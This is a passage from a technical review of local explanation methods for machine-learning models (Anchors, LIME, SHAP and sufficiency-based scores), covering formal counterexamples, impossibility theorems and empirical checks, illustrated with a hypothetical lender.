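Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) ran the first such check a year after Anchors, in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained boosted trees on five datasets and translated them into logical constraints. For each explanation, they used a solver to search for an input that satisfied the explanation but got a different prediction.

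In one small example, the model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for this prediction was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. A rule without exceptions needed six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

The table shows how many explanations had a counterexample somewhere in the feature space. To test LIME, Ignatiev and colleagues treated its top features as a rule, using as many of them as an exact explanation had. A LIME explanation is not a claim that these features are enough to determine the prediction.

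| Dataset | Anchors rules with a counterexample | LIME feature sets with a counterexample | Average conditions in Anchors rules | Average conditions in exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit) | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

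The lending rules probably did well because the model's predictions depended on few features. Even exact rules needed only 1.4 conditions on average. On the German credit data, exact rules needed nine conditions, while Anchors gave about two.

In these percentages, a rule with one exception among millions of inputs counts as wrong, just like a rule that fails half the time. The solver also searched every combination of feature values, including ones that no real person has. So the results show that anchors are usually not sufficient sets, but they don't measure how often anchors mislead people.

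In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how common the exceptions were. They encoded a binarized neural network, the rule and the set of allowed inputs as one logical formula, so that each solution was an allowed input that satisfied the rule. The rule's precision is the share of solutions with the original prediction. Counting exactly was infeasible, so they used an approximate counter whose estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% probability. Its typical error in earlier tests was about 4%.

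Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 for 300 inputs per dataset, but the precision Narodytska and colleagues measured was lower by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for adult. When they counted only inputs that differed from the instance in at most half of the features the explanation left free, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

Most of this gap probably comes from the difference in distributions rather than from unlucky samples. The counter weights every combination equally, whereas Anchors fills in values from real rows. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on data from the same three sources, though with other models, and found average precisions between 93.4% and 99.7%. Both sets of measurements can be right, because an anchor may be accurate for people like those in the data and still fail for a third of all possible combinations.

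Later checks have found similar problems. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, repeated the original experiments with three datasets and four types of model, and looked for conflicts between anchors. Two anchors conflict if they give different predictions and some input satisfies both. For the lender, "if income is high, approve" conflicts with "if debt is high and there is no guarantor, refuse", because an applicant can meet all three conditions. We can tell without running the model that at least one of the two rules must be wrong about that applicant.

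Ribeiro and colleagues expected conflicts to be unlikely. Siala and colleagues found them for all 12 combinations of dataset and model, in 0.25% to 9.38% of the pairs of rules with different predictions. For a neural network on the adult data, 597 rules produced 3,212 conflicting pairs. Some conflicts may involve people who could not exist, because the check excluded only contradictions within a single feature.

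Restricting the inputs to a region around the instance doesn't always make an anchor's rule hold. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tested anchors for image classifiers while letting the pixels outside the explanation change only by a bounded amount. They could verify that the explanation was sufficient in 25% of cases for handwritten digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for small photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Verifiers that use approximations can fail to confirm a sufficient explanation, so the true shares may be higher. A counterexample in such a region is more worrying than one far away because it is close to the image the user asked about.

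### When is a small error rate enough?

*Explainability is Not a Game* objects that rules from Anchors may be unsound, whereas abductive explanations always give sound rules. A defender of Anchors can reply that many decisions don't require soundness. The models in Siala and colleagues' experiments classified only 60% to 86% of their test cases correctly. For someone who uses such a model to predict real outcomes, a rule that misdescribes the model in 0.3% of cases adds very little error.

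Some evidence also suggests that imperfect rules help people. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new inputs, and let them answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, the students were right in 93% to 100% of the predictions they made, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 98% after one LIME explanation. They also made fewer predictions with anchors, which suggests that they could tell when a rule didn't apply. The study was small, and anchors did not always lead to higher accuracy. After a second explanation on the adult data, accuracy was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME.

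This reply seems right for debugging or for describing a model in general, if the error rate was measured on inputs like those that will occur in use. It is weaker for individual decisions, because exceptions are not random. Even at 97% precision, the lender's income rule fails the same group of applicants every time. Measuring precision separately for such a group would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to suspect that group. If a thousand samples from the group contained no exception, the limit on the error rate for that group would again be 0.3%.

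## What can a user infer from a correct explanation?

Suppose an applicant who earns £60,000 receives exact SHAP scores, and income's score is +0.10. The applicant wants to know whether earning £70,000 would help next time. That question is about a different input, and the answer can depend on information the scores don't contain.

Two hypothetical lenders rate each applicant between 0 and 1 using only income. All incomes from zero to £100,000 are equally common. Lender A's rating rises steadily with income from 0 to 1. Lender B's rating peaks at 2/3 for an income of £50,000 and falls steadily on either side to 1/3 at zero and £100,000.

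| Income | Lender A's rating | Lender B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| £60,000 (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £70,000 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Average over all incomes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP score of the applicant's income | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The applicant gets the same rating and the same explanation from both lenders. A £10,000 raise would improve the applicant's rating with lender A but worsen it with lender B.

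### No better than a coin

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, provided that the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet that condition. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency condition, and linearity means that adding two models adds their scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

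We can see how these properties cause the problem by writing lender B as lender A plus an adjustment. The adjustment depends only on income, equals zero at £60,000 and averages zero over all incomes. Its SHAP scores for this applicant are therefore all zero, so by linearity, adding it to any model, however complicated, leaves the applicant's scores unchanged. Near £60,000 the adjustment can slope up or down as steeply as we like, as long as it still averages zero over all incomes.

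Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user looks at the scores and decides whether to conclude, for example, that a slightly higher income would raise the rating. The test's sensitivity is the probability of drawing this conclusion when it is true, and its specificity is the probability of not drawing it when it is false. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. The theorem is that

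$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The two lenders show why. Let $p$ be the probability that the user concludes "more income helps" after seeing +0.10. The user sees the same thing for both lenders, so $p$ is the same. The conclusion is true for lender A, so sensitivity is at most $p$, and false for lender B, so specificity is at most $1-p$. A user who ignores the explanation and draws the conclusion with probability $p$ does equally well.

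The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It is positive for lender A at £60,000 and negative for lender B, so it gives the right answer for small enough changes. It can fail for larger ones. At £49,000, lender B's gradient is positive, but a £10,000 raise would take the applicant past the peak and lower the rating from 0.66 to 0.61.

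### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of explanations. One is recourse, where a person wants to know which change would improve their result. The other is finding spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the model's output depends on something it shouldn't.

Both zero and large SHAP scores can mislead the developer. Under lender A, an applicant with an income of £50,000 gets a score of zero for income because their rating happens to equal the average, even though the rating depends only on income. If another lender gives a rating of 1 to everyone above £40,000 and 0 to everyone else, the same applicant's income gets a score of +0.40, but changing it by less than £10,000 in either direction would not change the rating.

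Simple curves can cause the same problem as Lender B's peak. Suppose an insurer's risk estimate is the square of the difference, in decades, between a driver's age and the average age, and that these squares average 2.25. A driver one decade older than average has a risk of 1 and a SHAP score of −1.25. A user might take the negative score to mean that getting older lowers the risk, but every further year raises it. A driver two decades younger than average has a score of +1.75, although getting older would lower the risk. If ages are symmetric around the average, a user who reads the sign this way will be wrong about exactly half of all drivers.

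The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so it does not show whether networks trained on real data cause the same errors. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by explaining trained neural networks' predictions and comparing the resulting conclusions about recourse and spurious features with the networks' behaviour. SHAP often did little better than random guessing, while gradients and LIME tended to do better. That makes sense, because both tasks concern changes near the input. LIME's advantage presumably depends on its kernel width, since a wide kernel makes it less local.

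Another way to test explanations is to have people or other models use them to predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, which means predicting the output for the input that was explained, from counterfactual simulation, which means predicting it for a changed input. Our applicant's question requires counterfactual simulation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that, for language models, attributions put into words help much less with counterfactual simulation than the reasons a model gives for its own answer. According to its subtitle, a language model that acts as the predictor can bypass the explanation, so a correct prediction does not always mean that the explanation helped.

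Like LIME, SHAP can give importance to suppressor variables, which only help the model cancel out noise. Suppose savings predict repayment and a one-off bonus doesn't, but the bonus has inflated some applicants' bank balances. A good model subtracts the bonus from the balance, so the bonus gets a nonzero SHAP score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP among the methods with this problem.

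### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model about it. For our applicant, the task could be finding out whether a raise of up to £10,000 would, on average, lead to a higher rating than a pay cut of the same size. We draw a random amount, run the model once with the amount added and once with it subtracted, and average the differences over many such pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 runs, are enough to get within 0.05 of the true average with 95% probability, however many features the model has. KernelSHAP with 1,000 subsets and 100 background examples takes 100,000 runs, and we can't tell from its output whether the raise or the pay cut leads to the higher average rating.

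The hard part is deciding what to ask. An applicant who earns more might also pay off some debt, in which case the queries should change both features together. The result is also only an average, so lender B could still behave differently over a small range of incomes. Each new question needs new queries. Users often can't rely on SHAP scores for questions about recourse, although SHAP is appealing because one set of scores seems to answer many questions at once.

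### When does an explanation rule anything out?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation lets the user infer anything about other predictions that they couldn't have known without it. They start with the set of models that the user considers possible. Seeing the prediction narrows this set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that agree with it, and seeing the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, those that would also have produced that explanation.

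Almost any explanation excludes some model, so excluding models is not enough to make an explanation informative. Günther and colleagues draw a random sample of other inputs and look at the combinations of outputs that the models in each set can produce on it. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the sample, some model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ produces a combination that no model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ does. It is uninformative if, for almost every finite sample, it rules out no combination that was possible before.

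The lender with three yes-or-no features can approve or refuse the eight kinds of applicant in 256 ways, and our original applicant is approved in 128 of them. Suppose the user also knows that all eight kinds are equally likely, and learns that the SHAP scores are 7/24, 7/24 and −5/24. Only one of the 128 classifiers gives these scores, so the user can work out the lender's decision for every kind of applicant. The missing guarantor's score is enough on its own, because −5/24 is the lowest score that an approved applicant's feature can have, and only one set of decisions produces it.

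Rules exclude fewer classifiers. The rule "if income is high, the lender approves", with a precision of 3/4, leaves 48 of the 128, because the lender must refuse exactly one of the other three kinds of high-income applicant. The rule "if income is high and debt is low", with a precision of 1, leaves 64. The first rule excludes more classifiers, but only the second determines the decision for another kind of applicant, guaranteeing approval for those with high income, low debt and a guarantor.

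### Why deep trees defeat SHAP

Günther and colleagues find that SHAP becomes uninformative when the features are continuous and the class of models is rich enough. They prove this for interventional SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth.

Suppose a lender's decision tree uses income and debt, both measured so exactly that no two applicants share a value. SHAP runs the tree on inputs that mix an applicant's values with values from the background data. A mixture that keeps neither of the applicant's values is just a background example, and it affects the SHAP scores only through the tree's average output. The scores therefore depend only on the tree's outputs for inputs that share a value with the applicant and on its average output over the background data.

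Now take any 1,000 other applicants, and any ratings between 0 and 1 that we want the tree to give them. We change the tree in three steps:

1. Put a tiny box around each of the 1,000 applicants, small enough to contain no input that shares a value with our applicant. Make the tree return the rating we want inside each box.
2. If each box has a probability of one in a million, these changes shift the average output by at most 0.001. Pick another region, with a probability of 0.1, that also contains no input sharing a value with our applicant.
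3. Change the output in that region by at most 0.01 to bring the average back to where it was.

Our applicant's prediction and SHAP scores are unchanged, but the 1,000 others now have whatever ratings we chose. The third step fails if the tree gave everyone a rating of 1, because a user could tell this from the average alone. Otherwise, a tree of unlimited depth can always make enough cuts for the boxes.

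The argument also applies to additive models if their separate functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. We can recover such functions from the SHAP scores of many applicants, but one applicant's scores give each function's value at only one point, relative to its average. Günther and colleagues show that the argument holds for any finite number of explanations, because the functions can still vary arbitrarily between the feature values we have seen.

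The result changes if the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and some samples are so varied that a tree needs all its leaves to fit them. No region is then free for correcting the average, so the tree can't match both the sample and an arbitrary set of SHAP scores.

In the simplest case, the lender asks one question about one feature and then approves or refuses. Suppose it approves an applicant with an income of £70,000, and income has a SHAP score of +0.40 while all other features have zero. The lender must approve 60% of applicants. These can't be the 60% with the lowest incomes, since the applicant isn't among them, so the lender approves everyone who earns more than £40,000. A user who knows the tree is this simple can reconstruct it from one explanation.

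### Exceptions and exact boundaries

Günther and colleagues prove that, with trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is uninformative if its precision is below 1, even though it covers a whole region and so looks much more informative than a SHAP score. Suppose a rule predicts approval with a precision of 95%. For any finite sample of applicants who satisfy the rule, we can put each of them in a tiny box where the lender refuses. If the boxes together make up less than 5% of the region, we add refusals elsewhere until the precision is exactly 95%. Every applicant in the sample could therefore be an exception to the rule.

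This is impossible at a precision of 1. The exceptions then have a total probability of zero, so a random sample almost surely contains none, and the user knows the decision for everyone in the sample who satisfies the rule.

Counterfactual explanations, which show the user an input that gets a different decision, differ in the same way. If the lender shows our applicant a person it would refuse, the applicant learns only about that person. But if that person is the *nearest* one the lender would refuse, the applicant can also infer that everyone closer gets the same decision as the applicant. Günther and colleagues note that practical methods, which search heuristically, can't guarantee that the person shown is the nearest.

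The table lists which background knowledge is enough to make each explanation informative, assuming continuous features whose values can occur anywhere in the input space.

| Explanation | Not enough | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the output is smooth and its slope is limited | the slope also changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | the model is a decision tree | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | the model is a decision tree | the tree's depth is limited |
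| Anchor with precision 1 | | the model is a decision tree |
| Some input with a different decision | the model is a decision tree, or its output is continuous | the tree's depth is limited |
| The nearest input with a different decision | | the model is a decision tree, or its output is continuous |

### How far do these results reach?

An explanation that is "uninformative" in this technical sense can still tell us something. If an anchor has a precision of 95% and we draw 100 new applicants who satisfy its rule from the same distribution, we should expect about 95 approvals. The definition does not account for this because it fixes the sample first and then allows the model to be chosen so that it treats the sample badly. A real lender chooses its model before the new applicants arrive. Günther and colleagues' result rules out conclusions that are certain, and they leave conclusions that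 hold with high probability to future work.

The result for many explanations needs the same caution. If 1,000 SHAP scores for income lie on a smooth curve, a large jump between two neighbouring points is possible but seems unlikely. How unlikely depends on how the owner built the model, which a user can't infer from the scores alone.

The assumption that features are continuous also matters, because with yes-or-no features other applicants share many of our applicant's values and the construction with boxes fails. Dependence between features can make explanations uninformative again. Günther and colleagues consider two features that always agree, and models that are constant on each cell of a grid and have an average output of zero. Interventional SHAP is informative for grid models if every cell can occur. It is uninformative when the two features always agree, because the scores then depend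 on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur, and we can change those outputs freely.

An explanation can also be informative in the formal sense but give a user very little information. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth at most six is equivalent to a single tree of depth 3,000, so its SHAP scores count as informative. But the proof relies on a sample that uses all the leaves of that single tree, and there could be $2^{3000}$ of them. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

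Both theorems allow for every model in a rich class, but a user may have good reason to expect a better-behaved one. The best reply to this is that Bilodeau and colleagues found the problem in experiments on ordinary trained networks. More recent evidence is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They trained classifiers to recognise positive film reviews from these features, computed attributions for the classifiers, and compared the attributions with the effects of changing the features in the language model itself.

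For the neural-network classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28, and it had no significant correlation with their direction. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right about effects. A separate test with edited sentences measured how well the methods picked out the features whose activity an edit had changed. They did much better than chance when the edit added a positive or negative phrase (0.79, where 0.5 is chance) but not when it removed one (0.52). However, the methods explained the classifiers, while the effects were measured on the language model's own output. Some of the mismatch between SHAP and the measured effects may therefore come from differences between the classifiers and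 the language model rather than from SHAP.

### What would make the inference valid?

Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful local explanations for every input are possible only if the model is already simple. This means that the user needs both the explanation and a fact about the model's complexity. That fact can be a depth limit for trees, but for models with smooth outputs it has to be the right kind of smoothness.

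A Lipschitz bound limits how steep the model can be. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that this alone doesn't solve SHAP's problem, and our example of the two lenders shows why. Neither lender's rating changes by more than 0.01 per £1,000 of income, yet the answers for the two are opposite. A limit on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, does help.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) makes this precise for attributions relative to a single reference input. It assumes the method is complete and linear and gives zero to features the model ignores. For a smooth model, each score then equals the model's slope with respect to the feature times the feature's distance from its reference value, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model can change the scores only a little, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's maximum curvature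 and to the number of features. The remainder is zero for a linear model.

Suppose a smooth rating depends only on income. The reference person earns £50,000, the applicant earns £60,000, and income has a score of +0.10, so the average slope between the two incomes is 0.01 per £1,000. If the slope can't change by more than 0.001 for each additional £1,000, the slope at £60,000 differs from this average by at most 0.005, so it is at least 0.005. The applicant's income would have to rise by at least £5,000 before the slope reached zero, and by at least another £5,000 before the rating fell back to its current level. The applicant can therefore conclude that any raise of less than £10,000 would improve the rating.

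The choice of reference person matters as much as the curvature. With a reference person on £20,000 and a score of +0.40, the average slope is again 0.01, but the margin of error grows to 0.02, so the applicant can't tell whether the slope is positive. If the applicant earned less than the reference person, a positive score would instead suggest that lower incomes get better ratings.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive, because the axioms push different methods towards the same answer and could give those methods the known faults of the slope-times-input method. But for a user who wants to know about small changes to the input, SHAP's closeness to the slope is an advantage.

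The limit on curvature only has to hold near the input being explained. Günther and colleagues propose adding a radius to a gradient explanation, along with a limit on how quickly the gradient changes within it. They call such an explanation locally stable, and prove that it is informative even if the user knows only that the model's slopes are continuous and limited. If the gradient at an income of £60,000 is 0.01 per £1,000 and changes by at most 0.001 per £1,000 within a radius of £15,000, any raise of up to £15,000 would increase the rating, whatever the model does at higher incomes. Queries alone can't establish these limits, so they have to come from someone who can analyse the model's internals.

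## Do exact SHAP scores misrank features?

Many people use SHAP scores only to rank features, assuming that the feature with the largest score mattered most. Létoffé and colleagues argue that even exact scores can produce the wrong ranking. They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many papers that rely on SHAP.

Létoffé and colleagues use sufficient sets to define a correct ranking. A feature is relevant to a prediction if at least one abductive explanation contains it, and irrelevant if none does. Our approved applicant has only one abductive explanation, {income, debt}, so income and debt are relevant and the missing guarantor is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues require irrelevant features to score zero and relevant features to have nonzero scores. The missing guarantor's score of −5/24 breaks this rule, but ranking by absolute value still correctly places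 it below income and debt, which score 7/24 each.

### A score of zero for the feature that fixes the output

In their simplest example, the ranking is wrong too. A model has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all four inputs are equally likely:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the instance) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

If $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. The only abductive explanation is therefore $\{x_1\}$, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. To get the SHAP scores, we need the average output for each set of known features. It is 3/4 if we know nothing, 1 if we know $x_1$, 5/4 if we know $x_2$, and 1 if we know both.

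| Order | Change from $x_1$ | Change from $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | +1/4 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | −1/4 | +1/2 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0 | 1/4 |

Each order counts for half, so $x_1$ scores 1/8 − 1/8 = 0 even though it fixes the output, and the irrelevant feature $x_2$ gets all the credit. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a general version. For any nonzero $\alpha$, if the last two outputs are $1+2\alpha$ and $1-6\alpha$, then $x_1$ still scores zero and $x_2$ scores $\alpha$.

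*Explainability is Not a Game* has an example with a more realistic story. A college uses a decision tree to predict how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. For honours students the prediction is always 1. For other students it is 0, except that arts students get 7 if they come from an urban household and 4 if they don't. The instance is an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Her honours status gets a score of 0, her household 0.08 and her field of study −0.5. If we lower the predictions for arts students without honours from 7 and 4 to 3 and 2, her honours status gets 0.28 and ranks first, even though no honours student's prediction has changed.

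These models jump abruptly from one output to another, but that isn't the cause of the problem. Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous models that have a Lipschitz bound and still give the deciding feature a score of zero. They report that the same can happen with models that are differentiable any number of times. We can see why by letting both features of the first example take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and using the formula

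$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 + (1 - x_1)\left(2x_2 - \tfrac{3}{2}\right)$$

This smooth function has the same four outputs at the corners. It also has the same average output for each set of known features, so the scores are again 0 and 1/4. Setting $x_1$ to 1 still removes any influence of $x_2$.

### The case for the scores

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) list objections to their argument, including some that others had raised against their earlier reports. The most important is that relevance and SHAP scores may measure different things.

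A SHAP score measures how much the expected output changes when we learn a feature, averaged over the orders in which the features can be learned. In the two-feature model, learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and learning it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. These changes average to zero, so zero is the correct score for $x_1$. The scores must add up to the difference of 1/4 between the output and the average output, so $x_2$ gets 1/4. This doesn't break the rule that a dummy player gets nothing, because $x_2$ changes the output whenever $x_1$ is 0.

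An observation in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), another paper critical of SHAP, supports this reading. Once the known features form a sufficient set, learning another one doesn't change the expected output. Every nonzero contribution to a feature's score therefore comes from adding it to a set that is not yet sufficient. The scores describe how the expected output changes before the known features determine the prediction, whereas relevance depends on which features are enough to determine it.

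Relevance also ignores how often a feature matters. Suppose a lender with 30 yes-or-no features refuses one combination and approves the other billion or so. For an applicant who differs from the refused combination in every feature, any single feature is enough to guarantee approval, so all 30 are relevant. Their SHAP scores add up to less than a billionth. Scores near zero seem more informative than a list of 30 relevant features for someone who wants to know what affects this lender's decisions in practice.

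Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence of SHAP, from researchers who acknowledge its limitations but point to its demonstrated effectiveness and to discoveries published in journals such as *Science*. These researchers also note that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour. That is a good answer to the citation count but a weaker one to the discoveries, because if scientists confirmed a finding independently, it doesn't matter much whether the score that led them to it measured sufficiency.

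### How often does it happen?

The examples so far were built to produce a misranking, so they don't show how common the problem is. Marques-Silva reports counts for all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. A function counts toward that 62% even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. By his figures, the problem occurs in at most 10% of all function-input pairs.

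An irrelevant feature has the largest score in only 1.9% of the functions, and for at most 0.2% of the combinations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of features from four up.

Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore also examined two decision trees published by others, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the meningitis tree's 768 possible inputs (19.7%) and 82 of the fruit tree's 486 (about 17%). For five decision diagrams that they built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. This is reasonable evidence that misranking isn't confined to contrived models. However, the percentages for the trees count every possible input equally, so they aren't the shares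 of real cases affected.

One of the meningitis cases closely resembles our lender. The patient is over five years old and has no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). The prediction has two abductive explanations, {age, vomiting} and {age, zone}, where the zone is rural, peri-urban or urban. Vomiting and zone each get a score of 0.04, while the absence of petechiae, which is irrelevant because it appears in neither explanation, gets −0.14. The tree makes the same prediction for everyone who has petechiae, so their absence lowers the expected output, just as the missing guarantor did.

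This is a misranking only if we compare absolute values. A reader who looks at the sign can see that the absence of petechiae counted against the prediction, and so can't have been the reason for it. The sign doesn't help with the two-feature model, where the irrelevant feature has a positive score.

### The critics' answer

Huang and Marques-Silva reply that if a feature can decide the prediction and still score zero, they can't see how to interpret the scores without misleading people. They add that relevance matches what an attacker would need to know. If someone changes the prediction by altering as few features as possible, all the altered features are relevant. In the two-feature model, changing the output requires changing $x_1$. This support is less independent than it looks, because a minimal set of such changes is a contrastive explanation, and the features that appear in contrastive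 explanations are exactly those that appear in abductive ones.

Their reply is strongest against what advocates have claimed for Shapley values. They quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko claim that the contributions reflect any effect the features might have on the output. The two-feature model refutes this in the ordinary sense of "effect", because $x_1$ has two effects and its score of zero shows neither. Such claims encourage users to misread zero as "this feature didn't matter".

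They answer the objection that their examples are artificial by saying that one counterexample is enough to show a theory is unsound. One counterexample does refute a universal claim, such as "a score of zero means no influence", but it doesn't tell a user how much to trust the ranking for a particular model. They also point out that exact scores are usually infeasible to compute for the complex models people use in practice, so nobody can count the misrankings in those models.

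Huang and Marques-Silva challenge defenders of SHAP scores to identify families of models for which the scores provably never mislead. Additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, come close. If a sufficient set of features must guarantee exactly the same numerical output, it has to include every feature whose function isn't constant, because changing that feature alone could change the output. The irrelevant features are then those with constant functions, and their interventional scores are always zero. However, a relevant feature can also score zero if its contribution happens to equal its average contribution.

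A different background sometimes solves the problem. In initial experiments by Huang and Marques-Silva, scores relative to a single reference input did even worse. Of the backgrounds compared earlier for our lender, the single reference person gives the irrelevant guarantor feature the largest score, while the three refused combinations give scores that agree perfectly with relevance. But in the two-feature model, $x_1$ still gets a score of zero when the background contains only the two inputs with a different output.

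### Scores based on sufficiency

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, don't blame Shapley's formula. They blame the value function, and propose to replace it.

*Explainability is Not a Game* gives two causes of the misleading scores. The calculation uses the output values as numbers, and it counts the contributions of all subsets of features. An earlier repair, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), addresses the first cause. Its value function is the probability that the model repeats its prediction when we fix the known features, which is the precision of the corresponding rule. In the two-feature model, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1/2 and $x_2$ a score of 0. But our lender's average output for an approved applicant is already the probability of approval, so the scores stay the same and the missing guarantor still scores −5/24. Marques-Silva acknowledges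 that this repair does not solve the problems with yes-or-no classifiers.

The later repair allows only two values:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is a sufficient set} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature's score is then the share of orders in which learning it completes a sufficient set. In 1954 Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same kind of game to measure voting power, with winning coalitions in place of sufficient sets. Here are the new scores for three cases:

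| Case | Scores |
|---|---|
| Two-feature model | $x_1$: 1, $x_2$: 0 |
| Applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor | income: 1/2, debt: 1/2, guarantor: 0 |
| The same applicant with a guarantor | income: 1/6, debt: 1/6, guarantor: 2/3 |

These scores are nonzero for exactly the relevant features, meaning those that belong to an abductive explanation. A feature in an abductive explanation completes a sufficient set in any ordering that puts the explanation's other features first, then that feature, then the rest. Conversely, if a feature completes a sufficient set in some ordering, that set contains an abductive explanation, which must include the feature. The scores also work for outputs that aren't numbers, such as names of species, and don't depend on how common each input is.

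These scores leave out some information. They are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction. They always add up to 1, so their total doesn't show how unusual the prediction was. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) themselves call such value functions coarse. Every insufficient set of features gets a value of 0, whether it rules out nearly all the inputs that would change the prediction or none of them.

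Their alternative, AxFi, gives partial credit for ruling out such inputs. In one of their examples, any two of three features are sufficient, so the 0-or-1 value function gives each feature 1/3. Changing the prediction requires changing two features at once. One input that does so differs in the first and second features, four differ in the first and third, and two differ in the second and third. Dividing each input equally between its two changed features gives the three features shares of 36%, 21% and 43%. By counting how many inputs a feature affects, they accept part of the case for SHAP.

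### What nuSHAP computes

nuSHAP, the software for the 0-or-1 scores, is still a prototype, according to Marques-Silva. It uses permutation sampling, with settings meant to keep a score's error below 0.0015 with 98.5% probability. It has to check whether each set of features it encounters is sufficient.

For complex models, a logical solver would take too long to check a set's rule against every possible input, so nuSHAP also has a model-agnostic form. In this form, a set passes if its rule has no exception in a sample of inputs with known predictions. The error bound accounts for the random choice of orders but not for inputs missing from the sample.

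Leaving one input out of the sample can change the scores greatly. Suppose the sample contains seven of our lender's eight kinds of applicant, but not the one with high income, high debt and no guarantor. The lender approves every high-income applicant in the sample, so income alone appears sufficient. Income's score rises from 1/2 to 1, and debt's falls from 1/2 to 0.

If the check compares exact incomes and no one else in the sample has the applicant's income, income passes automatically, and so does any other feature with a unique value. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore use definitions that group continuous values into ranges and allow similar values to count as equal.

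### How different are the two rankings?

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, using 50 instances from each table and 20 from MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits. They gave nuSHAP the same inputs that SHAP had sampled. They compared the two feature rankings by rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. With their settings, only the top five features count, and each position has half the weight of the one before. If the two methods disagree about the top feature, the overlap can't be much higher than 0.5.

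The table shows the results when SHAP's features are ranked by absolute score.

| Dataset | Model | Lowest overlap | Mean overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | decision tree | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| corral | logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| dna | boosted trees | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
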